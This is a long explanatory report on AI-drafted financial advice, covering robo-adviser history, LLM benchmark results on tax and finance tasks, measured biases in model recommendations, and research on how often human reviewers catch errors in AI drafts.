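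On 7 July 2015, Wealthfront unexpectedly cut its account minimum from $5,000 to $500, according to the Rady School of Management's *Robo Advisors*. Reher and Sokolinski (2024), in *Robo Advisors and Access to Wealth Management*, used the change to see who the higher minimum had shut out. Middle-class investors joined in larger numbers, but poor ones did not. A 2022 draft, *Automation and Inequality in Wealth Management*, put the increase in middle-class participation at 110%.

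Reher and Sokolinski estimated what the new clients gained by building a model of how people save and invest and fitting it to data on actual portfolios. The estimated gains were moderate, and were three times as large for middle-aged investors as for millennials. The Rady School of Management equates the average investor's gain to about a 5% annual pay rise. These estimates depend on how well the model describes people, so they are weaker evidence than a comparison of what people ended up with.

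In July 2015 Wealthfront was still making its false statement about wash sales, and it continued to do so for another ten months. If the estimates are roughly right, a middle-class saver did well to join anyway. That does little to excuse the false statement, which Wealthfront could have corrected at almost no cost. But it does suggest that an unchecked service with some faults can be better than none, which is the relevant comparison for a client who can't afford an adviser. The technician already has an adviser, so an unchecked service would have to be cheaper or better than the advice she gets now.

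### What people add when software picks the portfolio

*Robos That Come with a Human Touch* (Huang, 2026) describes a recent shift among robo-adviser firms from digital-only services to hybrids that offer access to a human adviser. Betterment, Fidelity and Vanguard are among the firms selling these hybrids. Since firms with well-tested software should have little need for advisers to catch errors in portfolios, the shift suggests that they also employ advisers for other reasons.

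The Vanguard data help to explain it. Advisers there had practically no influence on portfolios, so any effect they had on clients must have come from something else. Vanguard assigned new clients to whichever adviser was available, which is close to random. Greig and colleagues rated each adviser by the share of their other clients who stayed with the service, split the advisers at the median, and compared outcomes for the clients assigned to each half.

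After three years, 90.6% of clients with a high-retention adviser were still enrolled, compared with 86.8% of the rest. After a month of negative returns, the monthly chance of leaving rose from 0.45% to 0.58% among clients of low-retention advisers but stayed just under 0.35% among clients of high-retention advisers. Portfolios and returns were similar in both groups.

High-retention advisers mostly seem to have contacted clients before markets fell. They spent 133 minutes a year with each client, compared with 115 for low-retention advisers, and the difference came from meetings the adviser had arranged. Low-retention advisers increased their contact after markets fell, when reassurance was less effective. Their clients also spent more time looking for information on the website, and those who left were more likely to say that they disagreed with the investment philosophy or wanted to manage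 their own money.

From this behaviour, Greig and colleagues estimate that having a high-retention adviser instead of a low-retention one was worth as much to a client as an extra 0.3% in returns each year. On the average portfolio of about $758,000, that is roughly $2,300 a year. The estimate assumes that clients stay because they value the service, but some may stay because their adviser is persuasive. One of the researchers works at Vanguard, which earns fees from clients who stay. Every client had access to an adviser, so the study doesn't show how much worse off they would have been without one. The clients were also 64 years old on average and fairly wealthy, so a 30-year-old with $500 at Wealthfront might care much less.

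Persuasion is easier to isolate in the German savings bank experiment, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*. In it, 130 customers decided whether to invest in ten personal loans, before and after receiving advice from a model that predicted defaults. For four of the loans, the AI alone and the AI with a banker gave identical advice. Customers followed it 68% of the time when they believed it came from the AI alone and 79% when they knew a banker was involved. Across all ten loans, after adjusting for other differences between customers, the paper estimates the banker's effect at 15.5 percentage points.

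The customers don't seem to have thought that the banker made the advice more accurate. They followed it about as readily when the bank presented it as the banker's own work and didn't mention the AI, and a follow-up online experiment pointed to emotional trust as the main reason. The banker did not in fact improve accuracy, since seven of the ten loan recommendations that customers saw were right with or without a banker.

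Vanguard's advisers provided this kind of reassurance without having checked the portfolio. A firm that stopped reviewing AI drafts could therefore keep the meetings, and its clients might notice no difference. They might still assume that their adviser had read the plan, so the firm would have to tell them plainly that nobody had.

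## How accurate AI financial advice is

The best AI models fill in about nine out of ten important boxes on a US tax return correctly, but they complete fewer than two-thirds of returns without a mistake. Their investment advice is often sounder than what people do on their own, but the share of savings they recommend putting in stocks can change by more than 30 percentage points when a client chooses an adjacent answer on a form. These are different kinds of error, so a single accuracy figure can't describe them all.

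### Five kinds of error

An AI that drafts the technician's plan might get a fact or a rule wrong, such as quoting last year's limit on 401(k) contributions. It might also make an arithmetic error. At 5% a year, her $400,000 would grow to about $536,000 in six years. If the AI swapped two digits and wrote $563,000, her retirement would look safer than it is. Ordinary software can catch many errors like these.

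An AI can also omit something the client needs to know. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a set of test questions for AI advice, includes one from a 60-year-old with $40,000 in retirement savings who asks, "Am I on track?" Under common guidelines, a person should have saved eight to ten times their salary by that age, so the client badly needs to hear about the shortfall. An AI could leave it out by replying only that everyone's retirement journey is different and suggesting a financial adviser. An answer passes only if it says plainly that the savings are far too low, estimates the gap and explains what to do about it.

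A recommendation can be unsuitable even when the draft includes every relevant fact. For example, a plan might list the technician's need for the $60,000 in two years but still recommend investing it in shares.

Some errors can't be seen in any single draft. Suppose an AI recommends 58% in shares for men and 57% for women with the same finances. An adviser could defend either figure for either client, so every draft would pass review. Someone would have to compare a great many drafts to discover that the firm was treating women differently.

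*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, scores compliance, personalisation and accuracy separately because an AI can do well on some and badly on others. An answer that promises a guaranteed return fails on compliance, however good the rest of it is. A firm also cannot count on AI to catch every kind of mistake equally well. *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested LLMs on finding mistakes in financial documents. The models had most trouble with errors of reasoning, which take several steps of calculation and a knowledge of financial rules to spot.

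### Test scores in late 2026

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, do very well on the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, according to *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams* (2025). But the multiple-choice questions in those exams include the facts a candidate needs and three possible answers, while an adviser has to get the facts from the client and work out the possible plans.

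Scores are lower on tests that resemble paid work. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports scores of 60 to 90% across tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. The top 15 models were sometimes within three points of each other, so a firm might gain little accuracy by switching from one leading supplier to another.

Three newer tests show what such percentages can conceal. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* (2026) covers the kind of question a junior analyst answers from public companies' filings, and its *Tax Agent Bench* (2026) covers research into US corporate tax. For both, experts listed what each answer should contain and marked some items as essential. An answer that misses an essential item gets zero, while one that misses only other items loses only part of the marks. *TaxLab*, from the DAPLab research group at Columbia University, has AI agents complete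 individual tax returns for 55 invented cases. The agent receives some of the facts, an empty return and official guidance. A simulated taxpayer holds the remaining facts and answers only the specific question asked, so an agent that doesn't ask will leave something out.

| Test | Work tested | Best score with credit for partly right work | Best share fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vals AI, Finance Agent v2, October 2026 | Analysing company filings | 65.4% | 55.8% |
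| Vals AI, Tax Agent Bench, September 2026 | Corporate tax research | 77.6% | 49.2% |
| DAPLab, TaxLab, autumn 2026 models | Individual tax returns | 91.9% of key fields | 64.0% of returns |

A client relies on the whole document, so the last column is closer to what an adviser needs to know. It may still overstate the error rate, because some of the missing items would not have changed what the client did. DAPLab also counted how often the final outcome on the main tax form was right, and the best model was right on 81.8% of returns. The lowest error rate on these returns is therefore about 8%, 18% or 36%, depending on whether one counts fields, final outcomes or entire returns. A wrong final outcome is material and a wrong key field often is, so the rate of material errors is somewhere between 18% and 36%.

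The average also doesn't show which tasks have the most mistakes. The best score in Finance Agent v2 was 84.8% for analysing company earnings but 34.5% for building financial models. In TaxLab, Claude Opus 5.5 completed more perfect returns than any other model, but its error rate on the medical and dental deduction was 5.2 times its average. A firm that knew only the average would not know to check that deduction more carefully than the rest of the return.

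In the corporate tax test, most answers earned more than half the marks but still omitted something required. The three most accurate models also wrote the longest answers, averaging more than 2,300 words each, while the experts' own answers averaged 601. Long answers are a drawback in a co-pilot because the adviser has to read them in full. Different models can also make the same mistake. On one published question about state taxes, 11 of the 18 models failed the same essential check, so a firm that used one model to review another might have found them agreeing on the wrong answer.

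Progress has been quick. In July 2025, the best model in *TaxCalcBench* (2025) computed less than a third of tax returns correctly. The models used the wrong tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged eligibility. The comparison with TaxLab is loose, because *TaxCalcBench* tested the model alone, and only on calculation. Accounting Today's *AI can't do accounting benchmarks are asking the wrong question* objects to drawing broad conclusions from such tests, because they leave out the tax engine and other software a model would use in practice. That is a good objection for arithmetic and tax tables, which a tax engine handles reliably. But the engine uses only the facts entered into it, so the calculation would omit any income the client never mentioned.

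Accuracy does not always keep rising until it reaches 100%. Vals AI retired an older set of tax questions because scores had levelled off, with the best model at 80.4% (*TaxEval*, 2026). On open-ended investment research, the best freely downloadable model scored 46.4% in *FrontierFinance* (2026), close to the scores of the best models of any kind.

A correct answer may also be of limited use if nobody can tell how the AI reached it. Wang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026) argue in *BigFinanceBench* that another analyst must be able to see which source, accounting period and assumptions the AI used. An adviser who can't trace a figure in a draft has to work it out again, which uses up the time the AI saved.

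None of these tests measures how often a retirement plan or suitability letter contains a material error. *InvestorNerd* (2026) comes closer by comparing one AI planning tool with the process a certified financial planner follows. The tool matched the planner's process on most topics and did best on those its questionnaire covered, such as wills, life insurance and saving for education. It was weaker on depth and personal detail. For example, it calculated a household's yearly surplus from the midpoint of a range, while a planner would use the exact figures. A planner would also look for risks the client hadn't thought to mention.

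### If people followed the advice for life

Because retirement advice has no answer key, researchers can evaluate it by simulating what would happen to people who followed it. In *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to write three messages to an AI: one describing their finances, one asking how much to spend and one asking how to invest. The descriptions averaged 43 words, and only about a third mentioned a dollar amount.

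The researchers then created 1,000 simulated people and followed them from age 22 until they died, by age 90 at the latest. Each year, the program picked a set of messages written by someone of similar age, income and employment, replaced the numbers with the simulated person's own, and sent the result to GPT-5.2. Another model converted the reply into dollar amounts to spend, save and invest. The program applied those choices, then simulated a year of random pay changes, job losses and market returns.

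In three ways, the advice was better than what the respondents were doing:

- A third of respondents owned no shares at all. In the simulation almost everyone did, mostly through diversified funds, while individual shares and riskier assets such as cryptocurrency stayed small.
- The share of savings in the stock market fell with age after about 45, as standard theory recommends. Among the respondents it was roughly flat, or even rose until 55.
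- More than a fifth of respondents in every age group had less than $10,000. Virtually everyone in the simulation had more than that by age 30.

The advice was much worse when someone lost a job. Income fell by about half, and GPT-5.2's advice cut spending by about as much, even for people with plenty of accessible savings. In the economic model the researchers used for comparison, people drew on their savings and their spending barely fell. GPT-5.2 usually recommended building an emergency fund, but it did not recommend using the fund enough after a job loss.

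The advice also did little to rebalance portfolios, which robo-advisers do automatically. If a rising market took a client from 60% in shares to 66%, GPT-5.2 tended to suggest where to put new savings and leave existing holdings alone. Earlier research found that real households leave about half of such drift uncorrected, but under the AI's advice nearly all of it remained.

An adviser using a co-pilot could prevent some of these errors by giving the AI better information. When the researchers replaced the respondents' messages with a complete, structured description and told GPT-5.2 to act as a professional adviser, its advice about what to do after a job loss improved considerably. Its advice on rebalancing did not improve, so a firm would need a separate rule for that. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra had the same strengths and weaknesses when they answered the respondents' own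 messages.

Economists' theory of lifetime saving is only one standard of good advice. The AI recommended saving so much that, in the model, only someone who valued future spending above present spending would choose that amount. That may be an error or a sensible allowance for clients who save less than advised. The simulation also assumes that clients follow the AI's advice exactly, which few would manage for 40 years.

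### The gap between men and women

GPT-5.2's advice in response to messages written by women led to about $60,000 (4.1%) less wealth at age 60 than its advice in response to messages written by men, mainly because it recommended a smaller share in the stock market. To find out why, Choukhmane and colleagues took the messages that did not reveal the writer's gender and randomly added "I am a man" or "I am a woman".

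In a single year, the recommended share in diversified stock funds was 1.50 percentage points lower when a message was written by a woman and labelled as a woman's than when it was written by a man and labelled as a man's. Differences in what women and men wrote accounted for 0.96 points of this gap. For example, women were more likely to mention debt and safe investments, and men were more likely to mention shares. The other 0.54 points, about a third of the gap, came from the model's response to the label alone. Labels giving the client's race had no detectable effect of this kind.

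No adviser could spot a gap of 0.54 points by reading drafts. When GPT-5.2 was sent the same message five times, its recommendations for shares typically had a standard deviation of 6.5 points, about 12 times the effect of the label. If that were the only source of variation, a firm would need roughly 2,300 drafts with each label to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap. Software could generate those drafts overnight, but an adviser might not see that many new clients in a career.

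### When one answer decides the portfolio

An AI may read every fact about a client and still base its recommendation almost entirely on one of them, which *One Size Fits None* (Ross and Lo, 2026) calls heuristic collapse. Ross and Lo had four OpenAI models build portfolios from the same 20 products for 1,000 invented clients, whose ages, incomes and savings were almost unrelated to each other. Among real clients, older people tend to have more savings, so it is hard to tell whether age or savings influenced the advice.

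Ross and Lo then fitted a simple statistical model that predicted the AI's choices from the client's characteristics, and worked out how much each characteristic contributed to the prediction. If the contributions are shares *s* that add up to 1, feature concentration is the sum of their squares:

FC = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

If five characteristics count equally, FC is 5 × 0.2², or 0.2. If one of them carries 88% of the weight and the other four carry 3% each, FC is about 0.78. FC reaches its maximum of 1 when a single characteristic carries all the weight. The measure means little unless the statistical model predicts the AI's choices well, so Ross and Lo report the model's fit alongside each FC value.

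For GPT-4o's allocation to shares, feature concentration was 0.78 and the fit was good. In most of the models, the client's stated willingness to take risk accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and time horizon had far less weight, and income had almost none. GPT-5.4, the most capable of the four, spread the weight more evenly. Web search reduced the concentration in some cases, but it also made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more similar across clients.

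Risk tolerance should matter, but nobody knows exactly how much. Ross and Lo accept that reasonable advisers would choose different portfolios for the same client. They argue that suitability depends on several facts, so a rule that depends almost wholly on one of them can't be right, whichever portfolio is best.

An adviser who spot-checks drafts is unlikely to notice when the AI has ignored a detail about the client, because a single draft can't show what it would have recommended for a slightly different client. Suppose a client describes herself as comfortable with risk, and the AI recommends a portfolio heavy in shares, with an explanation that seems tailored to her because it mentions her age, her mortgage and her plan to retire at 64. To find out whether the retirement date affected the recommendation, the adviser would have to change it to next year, run the draft again and see whether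 the proportion of shares fell.

Such heavy reliance on one answer matters more because clients often change that answer. A US survey asked the same households in 2007 and again in 2009 how much financial risk they were willing to take, with four possible answers. Among households where the same person replied both times, 41% chose a different answer. In *Same Person, Different Advice*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models the details of 800 of these households twice, once with the 2007 risk answer and once with the 2009 answer, keeping everything else the same.

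The recommended share in stocks moved by 10 to 16 percentage points on average, depending on the model, and by 24 to 35 points for households whose answer had changed. Repeating an identical prompt moved it by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, so randomness in the models explains little of the difference. The recommended share moved by an average of 20 points for clients under 40, twice as much as for clients aged 60 and over.

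The 2008 financial crisis fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have become more cautious. But in a separate study, people rated their willingness to take risks and then rated it again within six months, with no crisis in between, and the difference between their two ratings changed the models' advice by 11 to 18 points.

Advice should respond to some extent when a client's answer changes. To estimate how much, Bakshi and colleagues used classical test theory, the statistics of unreliable measurements. The best estimate of a client's real attitude begins with what their age, wealth and other facts would predict, and then moves part of the way towards their stated answer. The fraction it moves is

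λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²)

where ρ is the correlation between the two answers and R² is the share of the variation in answers that the other facts explain. In the survey ρ was 0.47 and R² was 0.21, so λ is 0.33, and a change of one step in the answer should shift the estimate by only a third of a step. The models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as far as this standard would allow. The comparison rests on assumptions, including that all the changes in people's answers were noise. If the question were far more reliable, with ρ at 0.8, six of the seven models would still overreact, but by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.5.

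Asking the client about a changed answer solves most of the problem. In a further test with 200 households, the models received the client's previous answer and a new one that was one step away. When they gave advice at once, the recommended share moved by an average of 33.5 points, which would be $134,000 of the technician's $400,000. When the adviser asked one question about the difference and the client said the new answer was a mistake, the average change fell to 1.9 points, or $7,600. When the client confirmed the change was deliberate, the advice moved at least as far as it did without the question.

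Warning the models that such answers are unreliable worked less well. It cut the swing only to 17.8 points and roughly halved their response to genuine changes. In the main test, the same warning also raised the recommended stock allocation from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no risk.

The researchers wrote both the question and the client's replies, so 1.9 points is a best case. A real client might not know which answer was the mistake. The firm also needs to have kept the earlier answer, and somebody has to make sure the AI asks the question. Even so, asking one extra question takes very little work compared with reviewing the whole plan.

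### How good human advisers are

Clients who avoid AI will get their advice from a person, if they get any. Rumpf and colleagues (2026) compared an LLM's recommendations with those of professional and lay advisers. Bakshi and colleagues report that the LLM in this study responded about three times as strongly to stated risk tolerance as the human advisers did. A human adviser's recommendation would therefore probably change less if the technician stated a different risk tolerance.

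That steadiness can also come from failing to tailor advice to the client. Bakshi and colleagues also cite research showing that human advisers often give similar portfolios to clients with different profiles. An adviser who put 60% of every client's money in shares would never overreact to a questionnaire, but that mix would still be wrong for the technician's $60,000.

Human advisers also treat men and women differently. Choukhmane and colleagues note that, as with the AI, both the clients' requests and the advisers' responses contribute to the difference. The AI is easier to test because a firm can send it the same case thousands of times with only the gender changed, while a human adviser would soon notice the repetition.

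Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, found that about 7% of US advisers had a record of misconduct and that roughly a third of those were repeat offenders. These figures count advisers over their careers, so they can't be compared with the share of tax returns that an AI gets wrong. A fair comparison would have advisers and AI models draft complete plans for the same clients, with independent experts counting the material errors in both, and none of the studies described here did that.

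Many advisers who make poor recommendations believe in them. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) studied Canadian advisers who traded often, chased recent returns and preferred expensive, actively managed funds to cheap index funds. The advisers invested their own money in much the same way, and continued to after leaving the industry, so they evidently believed in what they recommended. If an AI drafted a plan built on cheap, diversified funds, as GPT-5.2 mostly did in the simulation, an adviser with these beliefs might change it to fit them and leave the client worse off.

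## How many errors human reviewers catch

How well review protects clients depends on two rates. The detection rate is the share of the AI's material errors that the reviewer finds and corrects. The rate of wrong corrections is the share of good drafts that the reviewer makes worse, for example by changing them to fit a mistaken belief.

### What review does to the number of errors

Leaving wrong corrections aside for a moment, the share of drafts still wrong after review is

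residual error rate = error rate × (1 − detection rate)

Suppose an AI gets 5% of its drafts wrong and the adviser catches 70% of those errors. The firm then installs a better model, which gets only 0.5% wrong. The adviser sees so few errors that she reads less carefully and catches only 40% of them. The table shows the results for 1,000 drafts, along with two cases that turn out worse. All the rates are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

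| Case | Error rate | Detection rate | Wrong drafts | Caught | Reach clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5% | 70% | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Much better model | 0.5% | 40% | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Slightly better model | 4% | 60% | 40 | 24 | 16 |
| Old error rate returns, adviser still relaxed | 5% | 40% | 50 | 20 | 30 |

With the much better model, the residual error rate falls from 1.5% to 0.3%, even though the adviser has become a worse reviewer. Clients would be better off than before even if she stopped reading, since 5 wrong drafts in every 1,000 would reach them instead of 15. Her review now catches 2 errors per 1,000 drafts instead of 35, so she reads 500 drafts for each error she catches, compared with about 29 before.

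The slightly better model makes fewer mistakes, but the adviser relaxes their checking by more than the improvement justifies, so one more error gets through than before. The situation in the last row could arise if a supplier's update made the model worse without anyone noticing. Clients would then receive twice as many wrong drafts as under the old model, because the adviser would still be reading as though errors were rare.

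Wrong corrections matter more as the AI improves, because there are more good drafts to spoil. If *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *w* the rate of wrong corrections, the full formula is

residual error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

With the old model, the adviser's review does more harm than good only if she spoils more than one good draft in 27. With the much better model, the limit is one in 500, which an adviser who believes in expensive funds could easily exceed.

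Addepar, which sells software to wealth managers, argues that human review is not optional in finance. It cites the German savings bank study, *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, but mentions only the effect on clients' trust. The first stage of that field experiment, in which bankers reviewed the AI's advice, gives a rough idea of both rates. Twenty-seven experienced bankers each judged ten personal loans, first alone and then with a risk estimate from the AI, a neural network trained on about a million past loans. They could earn ten euros for a correct recommendation.

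The bankers' final recommendations differed from the AI's 30% of the time and were 3 percentage points less accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Each recommendation was either to invest or not, so whenever a banker and the AI disagreed, one of them was right. The bankers must therefore have corrected 13 or 14 of every 100 AI recommendations and replaced 16 or 17 correct ones with wrong ones. If the AI was wrong about 27% of these loans, as it was in its wider test, the bankers corrected half of its errors and overrode nearly a quarter of its correct answers.

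The bankers saw only the seven facts about each loan that the AI had used. An adviser who sat through the technician's meeting may know about the $60,000 even if the AI's draft omits it, so the experiment probably understates what she can add. But it still counts against Addepar's use of the experiment, because the review that won clients' trust had not made the advice more accurate.

### Why people miss rare errors

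Much of the evidence on how rarity affects detection comes from people searching pictures. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for targets in simulated airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later paper on the same problem.

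Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one sitting, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during normal screening than in that sitting.

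A reviewer can also be good at finding common errors and bad at finding unusual ones. In a game described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. An adviser who corrects an outdated contribution limit every week may therefore become quick to spot that error but miss an inherited account treated as the client's own.

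Reading a retirement plan is different from scanning a picture, so the effect may not be the same size. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* points out that people in some of these experiments had also fallen into the habit of pressing the "nothing there" button. Advisers could form a similar habit with an "approve" button. A firm could guard against that fairly easily by holding approved letters for an hour so that the adviser can recall one.

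Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed decades of experiments on it, many with pilots and operators of control systems. They found that people monitor automation poorly mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, as they do for most of an adviser's working day. Biased users either fail to act because the machine raised no alarm or follow a wrong instruction despite evidence against it. The bias affected both experts and novices, and neither training nor instructions prevented it, so a memo reminding advisers to check AI drafts carefully is unlikely to help much.

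Unlike a cockpit warning light, an LLM explains its mistakes in good prose, which makes them harder for a reviewer to catch. When a person writes the draft, hesitant wording shows a supervisor where to look. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (Okumura, 2026) tested whether four leading models express similar caution when given statistics in which two things rose together but nothing showed that one caused the other. The models warned about this in 92 to 100% of trials when the prompt asked for academic scrutiny, but in only 7 to 18% when it asked for practical advice. They could evidently give the warning, but usually left it out of the kind of document an adviser reads. The scenarios concerned companies adopting AI, but an adviser could meet the same problem in a draft that recommends a fund because its past investors did well.

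Even a careful reviewer can't catch some errors without something to compare the draft with. A compliance officer who missed the technician's meeting and receives only the finished plan has no way to learn of the daughter's house, so his detection rate for that omission is zero however long he spends on the plan. He may be better than the adviser at catching a misquoted tax rule. A firm that reports one detection rate for all its reviewers and all kinds of error would hide these differences.

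### Experiments with people who check AI advice

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, August 2026) reports an online experiment in which participants chose between two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of correct choices by more than 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund cut it by almost 30. The chatbot's influence was just as strong when the researchers presented it as the bank's own and disclosed the bank's interest in the outcome. Human advisers paid to steer people also succeeded, but significantly less often.

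Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI or a discriminatory one. The professionals rejected nearly half of the recommendations, but they followed the advice in 55% of cases whichever AI gave it. The test was hard, because discrimination is rarely visible in a single case. The EU Policy Lab (2025), which is part of the European Commission, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

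People also accept faulty answers to questions that they could work out alone. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny. Their 1,372 participants accepted the AI's faulty reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Those who trusted AI more, or who enjoyed hard thinking less, surrendered more often.

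If an adviser's detection rate were 19.7%, the much better model in the table would leave 4 wrong drafts out of 1,000, and her review would catch only 1. Unlike the participants, advisers are trained and can lose their licence, so they may well do better. But none of these experiments had advisers check complete client plans written by an LLM, so a firm that wants to know its own detection rate will have to measure it.

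### When two do worse than one

On average, a person and an AI working together do worse than the better of the two alone, even though each could catch the other's mistakes. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found this by pooling 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination usually did better than people alone. It fell short of the better of the two most clearly on decisions, such as judging whether a review was fake, and tended to beat both when the task was to create something, such as a piece of text.

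The result also depended on whether the people or the AI were more accurate on their own. Adding the AI helped when the people were more accurate, because they could generally tell when to use it, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone. If a firm keeps prior review while its models improve, the AI may eventually become more accurate than the adviser on, say, tax calculations, and her corrections would then do more harm than good.

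The experiments in the analysis date from 2020 to mid-2023, so few involved LLMs. In many of the experiments, the person and the AI saw the same information, as at the savings bank. *The Value of Man in AI Man*, a study of small-business lending, cites evidence that people still add something when information is noisy, or when a decision depends on facts that are hard to put into a form. Financial advice involves many such facts. When the technician mentions her daughter, the adviser may be able to judge from her tone whether the $60,000 is a firm promise, which may not be clear from a transcript.

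A more recent field experiment on loans shows that a human–AI pair can outperform either alone. In an interview in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), one of its researchers explains that this happened when evaluators overrode the algorithm mainly where they noticed it contradicting itself. Decisions got worse when evaluators disagreed with it too often. Noticing inconsistencies was therefore much more useful than general scepticism about AI. An adviser should stop a draft plan that, for example, calls the technician cautious on page two and puts 80% of her savings in shares on page five.

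### Reviewed in name only

Advice firms rarely publish their mistakes, so examples from inside the industry tend to be anecdotes. Coney (2026), in *Why AI complacency is wealth management's most expensive bad habit*, describes an adviser who had "stopped looking" and almost missed an error about one trust provision in an AI summary of an estate plan. Coney sells AI systems to wealth firms, and the story supports the checking process that the article recommends, but it is plausible.

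A failure of review at Deloitte Australia is better documented. In 2025 the firm delivered a report on the country's welfare compliance system to a government department, for about A$440,000. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte's staff and the department both let these errors through, and the department published the report. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed them after publication. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations were unaffected.

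A false reference is easy to check, unlike a remark left out of a record of a meeting, because anyone can search for the title. The reviewers could have checked independently this way but apparently did not. Rudge, who knew the literature, saw works attributed to colleagues who had never written them. One scandal can't show how often reviewers miss invented references, because nobody counts the reports in which a reviewer caught them.

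Software companies keep much better records, and a study of one provides contrary evidence. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm whose technology chief had ordered them to double their output with AI. The unit of output was the pull request, a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it takes effect. Ten months later, the developers had roughly met the target, and AI was writing about 90% of the changes.

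Reviewers could not keep up with the number of changes, which grew 3.1 times from early 2025 while the number of reviewers grew 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that drew a written comment from a person fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but the number they approved without comment doubled. Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed declined slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

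The firm may have lost little when human review thinned out because much of that review had caught little of importance. But the firm had also substituted AI reviewers, whose coverage rose from 19% of changes to 84%. He and colleagues add that reversals are a coarse measure that can miss defects and code that is hard to maintain. They take the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality but do not rule out slower damage.

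An advice firm would have even more reason to be cautious about such a measure. Faulty code often breaks something within days, and a developer can restore the old version, but the technician might not discover until she is 64 that her plan used the wrong retirement date. If a firm cut its reviews and client complaints did not rise over the next year, that would be very weak evidence that the cut had done no harm.

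"Reviewed" can also mean something other than what a client would assume. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined AI-written changes on GitHub, a site where developers share code. Most of the changes received no review, and AI agents wrote most of the reviews there were. People often took part by giving the agent further instructions rather than by judging its work. An advice firm's log could likewise have a name and a time beside every plan, whether or not anybody had read the plans.

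### How to make reviewers better

Airports measure how many threats baggage screeners catch by using software to project a picture of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray image of a real bag. The software then immediately tells the screener it was a test. Screeners whose scores fall too low have to retrain. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) examined whether such tests also help people find real targets. Students searched for a letter T among Ls, and only 10% of the displays contained a T. When the researchers scattered 50 extra displays with a T among 250 ordinary ones, and gave feedback on the extra ones, the students found more of the real Ts, with hardly any increase in false alarms.

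In a second experiment, students searched for both a T and an O, and detection of each letter improved in proportion to how often the researchers had planted it. Detection of a letter they never planted improved little. Feedback raised accuracy overall and seemed to help most with the letter planted less often. Other remedies have done worse. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's group tried several methods, including forcing people to slow down, and found that only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. False alarms also rose in that work.

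An advice firm could plant errors in drafts, provided that its software stopped any planted draft from reaching a client. If it added 20 faulty drafts to 1,000 drafts containing 5 real errors, the adviser would see 25 wrong drafts in 1,020, about five times the natural rate, and would have more reason to stay alert. The firm could also estimate how often its advisers catch errors. If they caught 40 of 100 planted errors, the true rate would probably be between 30% and 50%. The planted errors would have to resemble real ones, including omissions, because advisers who saw only planted errors in contribution limits would learn to look mainly for those.

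An alternative to planting cases is to add a second reviewer. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people screen. Becker and colleagues call the evidence on double reading mixed, and much depends on how a firm combines the two opinions. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that pooling several people's judgements reduced misses in most conditions, though not where individuals were already missing more than half of the rare cases. This is because a majority vote helps only when each reviewer catches more than half of the errors. If three reviewers each catch 70% of errors independently, a majority vote catches 78%, but if each catches 40%, it catches only 35%. A firm whose advisers have grown inattentive should therefore investigate whenever any one of them objects. Two advisers who each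 catch 40% would together catch 64%, as long as they don't tend to miss the same errors.

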